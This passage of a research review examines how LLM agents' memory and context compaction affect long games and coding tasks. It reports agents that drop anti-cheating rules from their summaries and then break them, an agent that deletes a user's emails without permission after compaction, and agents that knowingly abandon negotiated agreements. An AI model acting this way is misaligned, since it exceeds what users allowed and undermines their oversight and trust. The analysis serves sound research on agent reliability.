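- *Reasoning.* The agent now writes that suspicion of player 1 is "consistent with the observations of other players". Neither the answers nor the reflection mentions another player who suspected player 1. Someone may have said so in the recent messages, which the paper doesn't print. Otherwise, the agent has turned its own guess into a shared opinion.
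- *Decision.* It notes that there is still too little evidence, then writes, "I vote to kill Player 1." This is its choice for the night, although it calls it a vote.

The missing decision to save the poison may have contributed to this outcome. But the doubt about player 1 was still there at the last step, and the agent acted despite it. The agent had also received a suggestion from earlier games to use its potions wisely.

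When Xu and colleagues removed the reflection and the suggestion, the agent poisoned player 4 instead, because player 4 had voted to kill the agent. They don't report whether either player was a werewolf, so we don't know which choice was better.

### A rolling summary that nobody removed

In *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave six GPT-3.5 agents playing Avalon a rolling summary much like AvalonBench's. Each agent saw the current round in full and a summary of all earlier rounds. Avalon eliminates no players, so an agent could not mistake a dead player for a living one.

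The researchers removed several parts of the agent in turn, but never the summary. The closest test removed a short analysis of the other players, which the model wrote from the summary. The agents' win rate fell from 90% to 60% on the good side and from 100% to 60% on the evil side. Each figure comes from ten games, so the differences are only three and four games. The test also concerns how the agent interprets the record, not the loss of facts from it.

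Many mistakes in these games had nothing to do with memory. Only 85% of GPT-3.5's responses followed the instructions for discussing, choosing players or voting. The harness counted an unclear vote on a team as approval, and it made a quest fail if an agent's choice on that quest was unclear. If the quest rule also applied to good players, a loyal servant could have made its own quest fail by wording its answer badly. The other agents would then have looked for a traitor, and an accurate summary would have preserved the misleading evidence.

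### What each study measured

Only Imel and colleagues measured the loss of particular facts. None of the seven studies checked whether a summary preserved the terms of a promise.

| Study | Check on the memory's contents | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and Zhu | None | Goal and believability scores |
| Guan and colleagues | None | Game results, accuracy in reading other players |
| Imel and colleagues | Count of facts in copied memories, but not in summaries | Correct choices |
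| Song and colleagues | Human review of the rewritten speeches, without an error rate | Answers and votes |
| Ellawela | Count of descriptive words, without a test of their accuracy | Places on teams, wins |
| Xu and colleagues | Examples of errors | Reasonable responses |
| Lan and colleagues | None | Wins |

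## Long competitions in which agents keep their own notes

An agent with a notebook decides what to keep, so the game also tests how well it takes notes. A model that would play well from a full transcript can still lose because it wrote poor notes. Researchers can compare the notebooks with the game's log to see what the agent wrote down and whether it was true.

### Twenty years in charge of a football club

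*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models manage simulated football clubs for 20 years of game time. The manager trades players, negotiates contracts, picks the team, invests in facilities and young players, and answers to a board that can fire it. A formula combines titles, squad value and growth in the club's net worth into a single score. On the solo track, each model played in three worlds against 15 scripted clubs. In the Arena, the 15 models and one script managed rival clubs in one shared world.

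The game stops 340 to 400 times for decisions. Each stop begins a new conversation, and the model can't see any of the earlier ones. The engine supplies most of the facts for free:

- the league position, cash, board confidence, injuries and open offers
- everything that has happened since the last stop
- the model's last 10 actions that changed something in the game
- on request, honors, season results and transfers from any point in the run

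Reasons and plans reach the next stop only through the notebook, which the harness includes every time. Wang and colleagues give "why I bought him" and "sell Y in winter" as examples of what belongs there. One command adds a note at the end, and another replaces the entire text. The models used these commands about once per stop.

The engine keeps track of contracts and offers, and the clubs can't send one another messages, so they make no informal promises that an agent could break after losing a note. An agent that loses a note can still drop a plan or forget how a rival club bargains.

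### Archives that only grow and plans that don't last

Wang and colleagues reconstructed every notebook at the end of each season and measured how much its wording had changed since the season before. They turned each version into a list of numbers $v$, one for each word or pair of words, with more weight on terms that are common in that version and rare in others. They then calculated the cosine similarity of consecutive versions:

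$$\text{similarity} = \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t \rVert \, \lVert v_{t+1} \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the text stayed the same, and 0 means the two versions share no terms. The median model averaged 0.31.

| Model | Average similarity | Place on the solo track |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.91 | 4th |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.81 | 9th |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.39 | 1st |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.31 | 15th |
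| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.23 | 8th |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.20 | 11th |

The paper describes two opposite failures. GPT-5.6 Sol kept adding notes until its notebook reached about 200,000 characters, so that the current state "drowns in history". Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max rewrote their notebooks so completely each season that, according to Wang and colleagues, no plan lasted long enough to carry out. Claude Fable 5, the winner, kept 3,000 to 6,000 characters of notes. It revised the details every season but kept its basic strategy.

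An agent that rewrites its whole notebook is in effect writing a rolling summary, so it could plausibly lose a plan in any rewrite. An agent that archives every note keeps all its plans, but it could also fail to find the one that still applies among hundreds that don't.

The scores support this account only weakly. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with its archive, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with a similarity not far from the winner's. In their overall comparison of abilities, Wang and colleagues give the best memory score to models whose similarity is closest to 0.35. But they chose that target because it did best in these same runs, so the runs can't also confirm it.

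The similarity score is also weak evidence of whether a plan lasted. Suppose an agent adds the same amount of text every season and never repeats an earlier term. After $n$ seasons, the similarity between the old notebook and the new one is $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$, which averages 0.93 over the 20 years. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.91 is therefore about what appending alone would produce, even if the agent changed its plans every year. An agent that restated the same plan in new words each season would get a low score. Changing "sell Y in winter" to "don't sell Y in winter" would hardly affect the score.

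The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. In the Arena, Gemini 3 Flash led the league after five years but finished 13th by score. At each crisis it started its notebook over with short-term problems, whereas Claude Fable 5 revised one plan for the whole 20 years. The rewriting may have hurt Gemini's club, or the crises may have caused the rewriting, since a club that is running out of money needs a new plan.

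Better notes wouldn't have fixed Claude Opus 4.8's failure to spend its cash. In year 10 it wrote that it should spend its idle cash on better players. In year 19 it noted that the scoring formula discounted its reserves and that it should spend them on young players. It still finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent.

Agents also wasted many bids, but it isn't known whether memory was the cause. On the solo track, the median model needed 30 offers for every player it signed, while a script that could read the sellers' hidden prices needed one. A seller raises its hidden price after each rejected bid, and clubs charge more to a buyer they have dealt with before. A record of which club refused which offer would be the closest thing in this game to an opponent record. Wang and colleagues treat the wasted bids as a failure to judge prices and don't compare them with the notebooks. The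 agents may have failed to write down the refusals, or written them down without learning from them.

### What the notebook audit checked

Wang and colleagues also had a language model read everything the agents wrote in their notebooks during the first seven years of the Arena. It rated ten notebooks as clean, five as having minor problems of style or upkeep, and none as broken. No agent invented players or finances, or lost track of its league position.

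This is only partly reassuring, because the engine supplied those facts throughout. An agent that forgot its league position would read the correct one at the next stop. The audit also looked for false or inconsistent statements, so it could easily miss an omission, such as a plan that disappeared when the agent rewrote its notes. It stopped 13 years before the end, when the archives were still fairly short.

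### One memory contract for every model

Wang and colleagues argue that benchmarks should give every model the same memory contract, meaning the same rules about what the harness supplies and what the agent must record itself. Twenty years of play produce more text than fits into any context window, so some of it must be left out. If the harness cut the text, the scores would partly measure the harness. When each agent keeps a notebook instead, the agents' memories differ only in what they write down.

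A common contract makes a game much easier to interpret because anyone with the logs can see exactly what the agent was shown. The published prompts of the Diplomacy harness leave this unclear.

But the scores compare only how well models manage when they have to keep notes in this particular way. A model that manages well but writes bad notes could get the same score as one with the opposite strengths. The two skills can be separated, since *From Player to Master* (2026) trains one model to write memories that another model uses to play.

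The designers' rules for the notebook also affect the result. Wang and colleagues describe the notebook as "bounded", yet one grew to 209,000 characters. A tight limit would have forced GPT-5.6 Sol to prune its archive, which might have raised or lowered its score.

Other designers have made different choices:

- *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which agents run online shops, allows at most 20 notes. An agent that rereads them fills up its context window, and they can drop out of it again like any other text.
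- *CEO-Bench* (2026) clears the agent's action history every simulated week and keeps only the system prompt and a file that the agent can edit.
- In *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulated society, agents keep separate notebooks for events, relationships and reflections. The prompt asks them to record who owes them, who lied to them and whom they owe, and to rate each entry's importance from 1 to 10. A meeting or trade offer rates a 5 and a promise made or broken an 8.

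*MicroVerse* comes closest to telling the agent to record commitments, but its prompt lets the agent decide whether to include each commitment's condition and date.

Each of these contracts can be fair to the models that play under it, but a ranking from one may not hold under another. Wang and colleagues could test this on their benchmark by rerunning the solo track with a different memory. A full run costs \$18 to \$191, so rerunning all 15 models in all three worlds would cost less than \$9,000.

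### Poker notes without the numbers

Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, varied what agents carried over from earlier play. The agents played no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and everyone shares up to five face-up cards. Players bet in up to four rounds, and anyone who won't match a bet has to fold. If all but one player fold, the hand ends and nobody has to show any cards.

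In the main tournament, seven models played 50 sessions of 20 hands. The memory had three layers:

- *Within a hand.* At every decision, the harness rebuilds a text with the cards, the bets in this hand and the agent's own earlier reasoning. It discards the text afterwards.
- *Within a session.* The agent keeps a notebook of up to 16,000 characters. After each hand, it reads an account of what happened and either leaves the notebook alone or returns a complete new version.
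- *Across sessions.* The harness stores the final notebook and can load it at the start of the next session.

The update prompt tells agents to store general lessons and profiles of their opponents, and not to store accounts of individual hands, chip counts, or exact pot and bet sizes. They don't need the chip counts because the harness prints every player's stack at each decision. It also prints statistics on how often each player has entered a hand and raised during the session.

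The harness doesn't reprint bets from earlier hands. If an opponent bets large amounts only with strong cards, the agent has to put this pattern into words, and it can't check its rule against the original bets later. An agent that follows the instructions therefore fills its notebook almost entirely with reflections.

In an example from Singla and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 made a large raise against Grok 4 in session 38 because it had noted that Grok folds to such raises, and Grok folded. But the prompt also showed that Grok had entered only 13% of hands, which is another reason to raise, so the example doesn't show that Claude needed the note. Singla and colleagues also write that Claude had built up the note over earlier sessions, but they state elsewhere that every tournament session began with an empty notebook.

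To measure the effect of old notes, the researchers had three models play ten pairs of ten-hand sessions. Both sessions in a pair used the same cards, but the model started with notes from an earlier tournament in only one of them. The table gives the average number of chips won or lost per session, from a starting stack of 1,000.

| Model | Condition A | Condition B | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
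| GPT-5.4 | +130.0 | +15.4 | +114.6 | 0.120 |
| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | +45.1 | −109.4 | 0.099 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 | −42.5 | 0.087 |

According to the main text, the models had the old notes in condition A, so the notes helped GPT-5.4 and hurt the other two. But according to the caption of the per-session table and the description of the test procedure, the models had the notes in condition B. If that is right, the notes hurt GPT-5.4 and helped the other two.

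None of the differences is statistically significant either way. GPT-5.4's ranged from −360 to +340 chips between pairs of sessions.

Claude's results varied less between sessions in condition A than in condition B. It lost between 35 and 80 chips in every session of condition A, as if it had folded nearly every hand, while its results in condition B ranged from −80 to +135. The old notes may have changed how much risk Claude took, even if their effect on its average result is uncertain. We can't tell whether they made Claude more or less cautious, because the paper contradicts itself about the conditions.

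Singla and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 used the old notes as helpful background, while Kimi K2 relied on them too much and gave too little weight to the current game. They didn't check whether the notes were accurate, and their explanation would fit just as well if the two models' results were swapped. They also conclude, directly contradicting Wang and colleagues, that a fair benchmark has to test each model with several kinds of memory. Their ablation is weak evidence for this, but a benchmark that uses only one kind of memory can't show whether its ranking depends on that choice.

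### Confident notes about the wrong opponent

*Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) reports a separate poker experiment on what agents write about one another. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played up to 100 hands per session. In 10 of the 20 sessions, the agents could keep a memory file, and in the other 10 the instructions forbade them to create files. In half of the sessions of each type, the agents also received advice on poker strategy.

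Claude Sonnet 4 then rated the files on a scale from 0, for no mention of opponents, to 5, for notes about what an opponent thinks of the agent. Agents with a file usually reached at least level 3, the level for predictions such as "when he checks the turn after betting the flop, he's likely weak". Agents without one always scored 0. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for agents to model their opponents.

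The control agents got zeros because the raters looked for opponent models in memory files, which these agents weren't allowed to write. They still received the game information in their context windows and may have formed views of their opponents that this measure couldn't detect.

Among agents given strategy advice, those with a notes file did play differently, following a standard cautious strategy in 67% of their opening decisions, compared with 79% for those without one. But the two groups also had different instructions, and writing about opponents may have changed the agents' play even if they never reread their notes. Lin and Hou suggest a control in which agents reflect on their opponents but can't save the result.

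They also checked 56 of the labels against what the players did. A label such as "aggressive" counted as right if the player was more aggressive than the table's average. Of the 56 labels, 31 (55.4%) were right, which is indistinguishable from guessing (p = 0.50). With so few labels, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 68%.

The agents did notice when a player stood out. They tended to use more emphatic labels for players who were further from the average (correlation 0.36, p = 0.005). But overall, they were barely better than chance at saying in which direction those players differed.

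One reason may be that the agents judged too soon. The first labels appeared within seven hands. The players entered about 35% of hands, and at that rate a player will enter four or more of the first seven about 20% of the time by chance. An agent could easily label such a player loose. All three players were also the same model, as in the repeated games of Avalon, so there may have been few lasting differences between them to find.

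A confident note can also keep an agent from discovering that the note is wrong. One agent wrote that its opponent Doyle calls too many bets, and told itself to "never call his river bets with one pair" (the river is the last round of betting). If Doyle does bluff on the river, an agent that follows this rule folds without seeing his cards, so it doesn't learn of its mistake. Similarly, if an agent playing France in Diplomacy writes in its notes that Germany is a liar, it makes no more deals with Germany and can't find out whether Germany would keep one.

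A wrong note does no harm if the agent ignores it or later corrects course. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) tests this by inserting plausible but wrong advice into the context of agents that carry out tasks on websites. The advice did harm when agents adopted it and failed to recover. Recovery should be harder in poker, where following a bad note can hide the evidence against it.

### What the notes can show about causes

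Claude Opus 4.8's notebook contained a plan, and the harness showed the plan to the model at every step, so the failure wasn't caused by an omission from its memory. This evidence doesn't show why the model kept the cash.

Checking a note against the record also takes care. Singla and colleagues give a statement Kimi K2 made while choosing a bet as an example of a hallucination. Kimi said it had a queen-high flush (five cards of one suit), and they say it had only four. By their own account, though, Kimi held the queen and jack of hearts, and the cards on the table were the four, two and six of hearts and the nine of diamonds. Kimi was right, because that makes five hearts.

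Showing that a note caused a move is harder, because the same event often leads to both. An agent that has just lost a big hand might write a note and play more carefully, but it would have played more carefully even without the note. Lin and Hou compared how agents played against an opponent before and after first labeling that player, for 43 pairs of players. Play changed about twice as much as it did for agents without memory at arbitrary points in the game, but a paired test found no significant effect (p = 0.26). The labels also came so early that the agents' earlier play was measured over very few hands, which makes large changes likely by chance.

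As in AvalonBench, comparing models doesn't isolate the effect of their memories. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that ran eight competing companies for 500 simulated days, with a new conversation for each decision period and a memory file that carried over. Qwen 3.8 Max followed explicit rules for when to reverse a change in prices or budgets, and it was one of only three models, out of eight, with a positive average score. The researchers offer the rules only as a possible explanation for that score, which was close to zero and changed sign when they repeated some of the runs.

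The direct way to test whether a note matters is to change only that note. Wang and colleagues leave such tests of their notebooks to future work, but researchers have run some in other settings. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents kept notes for 30 hours in a simulated world of blocks. Almost all of them discovered that they could make more blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. The researchers then erased every mention of this trick from one agent's files. Afterward, the agent built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on three other goals stayed the same.

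*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) copied runs at the point where the harness first cleared the context, then changed only the saved notes. Success fell by 14.1 percentage points with blank notes and by 11.5 with notes from a different task. These agents had been specially trained to use memory files, so others may depend less on their notes. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) uses a finer set of changes: an empty slot, scrambled advice, irrelevant advice, or meaningless symbols. If an agent does as well with all of these as with its original notes, the content of those notes wasn't helping.

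Researchers haven't yet erased an agent's note about a promise in a negotiation game. Doing so could show that the agent had relied on the note, but not how often agents lose such notes on their own.

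## What compaction loses in long single-agent tasks

Researchers have measured compaction most closely in single-agent tasks, such as writing software or searching the web. This is indirect evidence about strategic games, since the agents have no opponents and make no promises. It is still useful because a coding agent, like a Diplomacy agent, has to continue from a shortened record. The studies also use fairly recent models and start from known facts, so researchers can check which facts reach the summary.

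### Task scores under compaction

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran three benchmarks in a single harness. The agents had to reproduce machine learning papers (PaperBench), rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read (ProgramBench), or train a small language model (PostTrainBench). The researchers compared five kinds of compaction:

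- *Self-summary.* The model working on the task summarizes its own progress and continues from the summary. Most harnesses do this by default.
- *Clearing tool outputs.* The harness also deletes the older results of commands but keeps the commands.
- *Saving a copy.* The harness first writes the full history to a file, and the summary states where to find it.
- *Removing reasoning.* The harness deletes the model's older reasoning before the model writes the summary.
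- *Small summarizer.* A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary.

They also varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. This had no measurable effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, even though GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and 2 at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely reached the threshold. The study used only a few tasks per benchmark and two runs per setting, so it could easily have missed modest effects.

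None of the other four methods beat the self-summary, not even saving a complete copy.

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, compacted far more often. They limited Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to contexts of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens on six benchmarks of long tasks. Accuracy ranged from 3.7 points lower to 5.6 points higher than with the full history. However, their harness repeats the original task after every compaction, so the agent keeps its original instructions even if a summary omits them.

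### When the summaries are worse

When Haiku, a weaker model, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before, perhaps because Haiku and Opus come from the same company.

In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 200 real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.7-Flash worked on the bugs in every run, and only the model that wrote the summaries changed.

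| Summarizing model | Bugs fixed | Summaries per run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.5% | 1.010 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 50.5% | 1.075 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.0% | 1.126 |

The gap between the best and worst summarizer is 13 bugs. The table gives no margins of error, but elsewhere in the paper GLM-4.7-Flash with its own summaries averages 50.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The gain from Qwen3.5-27B is therefore probably real, while the small loss with Qwen3-30B-A3B could be chance. AvalonBench has no comparison of this kind.

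In one example from the same paper, a summary listed a database failure as the current test result, although a later test had passed. So the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed, and it failed the task. In the terms used for Diplomacy notes, this error was an outdated fact.

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to work in a Linux terminal. In one training campaign, the requested summary length didn't fit the context budget, so 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed and the harness kept only a short fragment of the history. The agent repeated work it had already finished, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs hit their time limits.

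This was an accident, not a controlled experiment, so something else may have caused part of the increase. But it shows how a memory fault can look like bad behavior. Nothing crashed and the runs kept producing scores, so someone who saw only the turn counts might have concluded that the agents were being thorough, or padding their work to earn more reward. Yang and colleagues point out that a penalty for long runs would not have fixed the fault.

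### Rules that disappeared

The ProgramBench prompt has three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program's source or binary, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. In Salle and colleagues' harness, these rules appear only in the first message, so after a compaction the agent sees them only if the summary repeats them. The summarization prompt includes an instruction to record "constraints, or preferences that should persist".

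Even so, the first summary in a run left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules. The tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. As with any rolling summary, the losses built up. The models differed widely:

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
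| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

These differences probably exaggerate the growth over time. The GPT models were already dropping more than one rule in their first summary, and they compacted much more often than Claude, so they make up more of the averages for later summaries.

Claude Sonnet 5 did the counting, and its labels mostly matched those of a researcher who labeled 110 of the summaries by hand. Where they differed, Sonnet had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

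Salle and colleagues also studied 44 real coding sessions in which people gave instructions as the work went on. Of the 269 instructions, 81% were kept in the next summary. Summaries lost only 6% of the instructions that described a feature to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

### Whether the agents then broke the rules

An agent doesn't necessarily break a rule that a summary has dropped. In ProgramBench runs that were clean up to the first compaction, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases when the summary had dropped it and 0.3% when the summary had kept it. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs on the two main tasks, 10 of them before any compaction, when the rules were still in its context. Someone who saw only a late summary without the rules might have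 wrongly blamed those violations on forgetting.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of harm from a lost instruction. A user asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails without permission before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message such as "continue" prompted it to go on, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

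The summary left out the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). When the summary kept the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 2 of 25 sessions (8%). The gap is large, although the sessions weren't fully independent because they combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the message. In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, so "continue" looked like permission to delete them.

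Like the French agent that leaves its army in Burgundy, this agent acted sensibly given its summary. But forgetting doesn't explain every case, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction.

### What an agent can find again

Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to where the information is stored. In these benchmarks, the goal stays the same and the agent's work is saved on disk. An agent that forgets which functions it has written can open the file and look. The rules against cheating were only in the context, so the agent had nowhere to look them up.

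*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this, though it didn't move information on or off the disk. It took tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three and stopped one successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of 12 models then compressed the history to about a tenth of its length, and the original agent tried to finish the task. For the coding and web search tasks, that agent was Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with summary results averaged over all 12 summarizers.

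| What the agent had | Stopped at 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: original files, no history | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Coding: edited files, no history | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Coding: edited files and summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| Search: no history | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Search: summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |

Late in a coding task, the edited files alone raised the success rate by 56 points. A web search leaves no such files, so the agent keeps only what is in the summary. In those tasks, the success rate was lower when compaction came later.

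The agent had only as many actions as the successful run had used from that point on. The main results don't include a version with the full history and the same limit, so some of the failures may come from the limit rather than the summaries. Belcak and colleagues saw little loss on questions about Wikipedia articles, possibly because an agent could search for a forgotten fact again.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol list the information each agent needed to continue, about 28 items per task, and compare the list with the summaries. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. Among failed runs, those with an important omission were 18 percentage points more likely to include repeated work, and those with a distorted fact were 7 points more likely to include a decision based on an unconfirmed guess.

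Losing facts can make an agent more error-prone even when it can look them up again. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested MiniMax-M3 in simulated apps that it could query without limit. The model's first action after a compaction was about 11 percentage points more likely to be blocked or cause an error than when it still had the full recent history.

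Storage on disk can explain why the scores held up, but not why the summaries kept some instructions and dropped others. In the real coding sessions, the judge saw only the summaries, and these kept descriptions of features far more often than limits on the work. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a record of what it isn't allowed to do.

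### From files to promises

None of these studies involved a game, so applying their findings to Diplomacy or Avalon is an inference, and it is stronger for some parts of the game state than for others.

| In a game | Closest match in these tasks | If the summary omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Public position | Files on disk | The harness supplies it again |
| Hidden resource counts | Findings from a web search | The agent has to infer them again, if it can |
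| The agent's own promises | Rules about how to work | Lost, unless another player brings them up |
| Other players' promises and private talk | Instructions given during a session | Lost, unless another player repeats them |
| Opponent records | Partly a log, partly conversation | Past moves may be available, but not what the player had said |
| Private plans | Reasons for earlier decisions | Lost, unless the agent can work them out from the position |

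Some promises resemble the dropped rules more closely than others. "I will support you into Belgium" describes an action, like a feature to build, while "I will leave Burgundy empty" sets a limit, like an instruction not to touch a file. If summaries of negotiations follow the same pattern as summaries of coding sessions, they should lose the promise about Burgundy more often. Researchers could test this by counting both kinds of promise in Diplomacy agents' diaries. Measuring how often agents break promises wouldn't be enough, because an agent can forget a promise and still happen to keep it.

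Belcak and colleagues imagine an agent that watches a long series of coin tosses and may later have to report any one of them. However good the summarizer is, a summary of fixed length eventually can't hold them all. A full record of when each of six rivals kept its word also grows as the game goes on, so it eventually won't fit in a fixed-length summary either.

These rates of loss don't carry over to strategic games. Summaries kept 81% of the instructions in the real coding sessions and about 69% of the ProgramBench rules at the first compaction. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long, mostly patched-together histories, and the methods they tested kept 17% on average. Most of those methods used small open-weight models, and two didn't use a language model to write a summary. With GPT-5.4-mini alone, the share kept ranged from about 7% to 98%, depending on the setting. A promise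 in a game also differs from a fixed rule because it may depend on a condition and expire after one turn.

### No opponent to exploit the loss

In these tasks, nobody gains when the agent forgets. The files stay as the agent left them, and the owner of the inbox would gladly repeat the instruction. But in Diplomacy, Germany could notice that France is vague about their deal and falsely claim that France had also promised to leave Picardy. A French agent with only a one-line summary couldn't check the claim. Unlike a file, an honest Germany might also remind France about Burgundy before the orders are due.

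Mistakes are also harder to undo in strategic games than in single-agent tasks. A coding agent that forgets finished work can usually redo it, which only takes time. But once France has left its army in Burgundy for a turn, it can't take back the order, and Germany will plan its next turn around the army's position.

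## Telling lost information from bad judgment and deliberate betrayal

When France leaves its army in Burgundy, Germany sees only that France broke its promise. The harness can log the text in the French agent's context and the reasoning the agent wrote before its order, which can help a researcher tell whether France forgot the promise, misjudged the situation or meant to betray Germany.

### Four explanations of a broken promise

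| The promise was | What the French agent's memory contains | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing about Burgundy | France withdraws once a researcher adds the missing promise |
| Present but wrong | "France will leave Picardy empty" | France acts on the false note, and withdraws from Burgundy once a researcher corrects it |
| Present but unused | The correct promise | France's reasoning ignores the promise, and a reminder to check its promises changes the order |
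| Knowingly broken | The correct promise | France's private plan mentions the promise and the attack, and a reminder changes little |

Much of what looks like bad judgment belongs in the third row. An agent can have the right fact in its prompt and never consider it, or consider it and draw the wrong conclusion.

The French order looks the same in all four cases, so the betrayal rates from the Diplomacy harness can't distinguish them. A researcher also has to check that the promise was still in force and that the agent's order was valid, since the harness orders units to hold when a model's answer fails.

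The explanations can overlap. An agent that has lost its promise to Germany might have broken it anyway. An agent that already plans to attack Germany may leave the promise out of its notes because it no longer intends to keep it, in which case the omission results from the decision to betray.

### Broken agreements in a short conversation

Forgetting is hard to rule out in a long game. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studied agreements that agents had to remember for only a few messages.

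Two agents buy resources such as wood, stone and gold from a shared pool. Each has a budget and three private projects, which turn particular mixes of resources into points. In each of four rounds, each agent can send up to five messages before submitting its purchases. If their combined order for any resource exceeds the supply, which the researchers call an overdraw, neither agent scores. The agents also write private reasoning that their partner can't see.

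Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds, covering every pairing. The researchers used only scenarios that each model had solved alone when it knew both sides' projects, so the models could do the arithmetic. Even so, 15.7% of rounds ended in an overdraw.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then read the games and labeled a round "agreement abandonment" if an agent's purchase contradicted its public commitment and the agent hadn't warned its partner. The label applied to 17.1% of all rounds and 41.7% of overdrawn ones, but only 7.4% of rounds with the best possible joint result. Some of this link is expected, because taking more than promised makes an overdraw more likely. Still, only about 190 of the 492 labeled rounds were overdrawn.

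A person also labeled 40 rounds, and their agreement with Gemini had a kappa of 0.63. The published rates imply that the person marked eight rounds and Gemini marked nine, and that six of these were the same. The 17.1% is therefore a rough figure.

The label also applies when an agent goes back on a tentative statement such as "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone," even if its partner never agreed to anything. In one example from the paper, an agent writes privately that its partner lied to it, tells the partner it is leaning toward fiber, and then buys mostly silicon. This looks more like retaliation than forgetting, but it gets the same label as an honest lapse.

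### Proposer amnesia

Yao and colleagues call it "proposer amnesia" when an agent proposes a split, its partner accepts, and the proposer then works out a different purchase as if it had never made the offer. In their example, agent B proposes to take 2 stone and 8 wood, leaving 8 stone and 2 wood for agent A. A accepts and buys its share, but B buys 2 stone and 10 wood. Their purchases total 12 wood and the pool holds only 10, so both score zero.

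According to the paper, B's final reasoning contains no reference to the agreement, but B writes that it will assume A took "around 5-8 stone as discussed", and it buys the agreed amount of stone. It seems to have followed the part of the deal about stone and ignored the part about wood. It also notes that 10 wood would let it run its best project twice, for 18 points instead of 9, "if supply allows it". B may have overlooked A's 2 wood or gambled that A wouldn't buy them.

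B had made the offer earlier in the same round and nothing had deleted it, which rules out the first explanation. "Amnesia" is therefore a misleading name if it suggests that the text was gone. The example fits the third explanation best, though the gamble would be closer to the fourth.

In a second example, Qwen proposes to take 6 stone and leave 4 for Claude, and Claude agrees. After Claude submits its purchase, Qwen calculates that 10 stone would earn it 27 points and writes that this is "much better than splitting stone", so it clearly hasn't lost track of the split. But it also writes that Claude can still get its stone, which is impossible if Qwen takes all 10. Qwen deliberately breaks the agreement and misjudges the result, and both agents score zero.

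### More information and less history

Yao and colleagues tested whether the agents broke agreements because they didn't know enough about each other. In 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 Mini, they put both sides' projects into the prompt. Rounds in which the agents held incompatible beliefs about the task fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, and overdraws fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. But the agents abandoned agreements almost as often, in 13.8% of rounds compared with 14.8% before, a difference of about five rounds in 480.

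Ignorance of the partner's needs therefore doesn't explain most of the abandonment in this pairing. The test provides weaker evidence about memory, because the added text described projects and didn't repeat what the agents had promised. Printing the agreed split again just before the purchase would test memory more directly.

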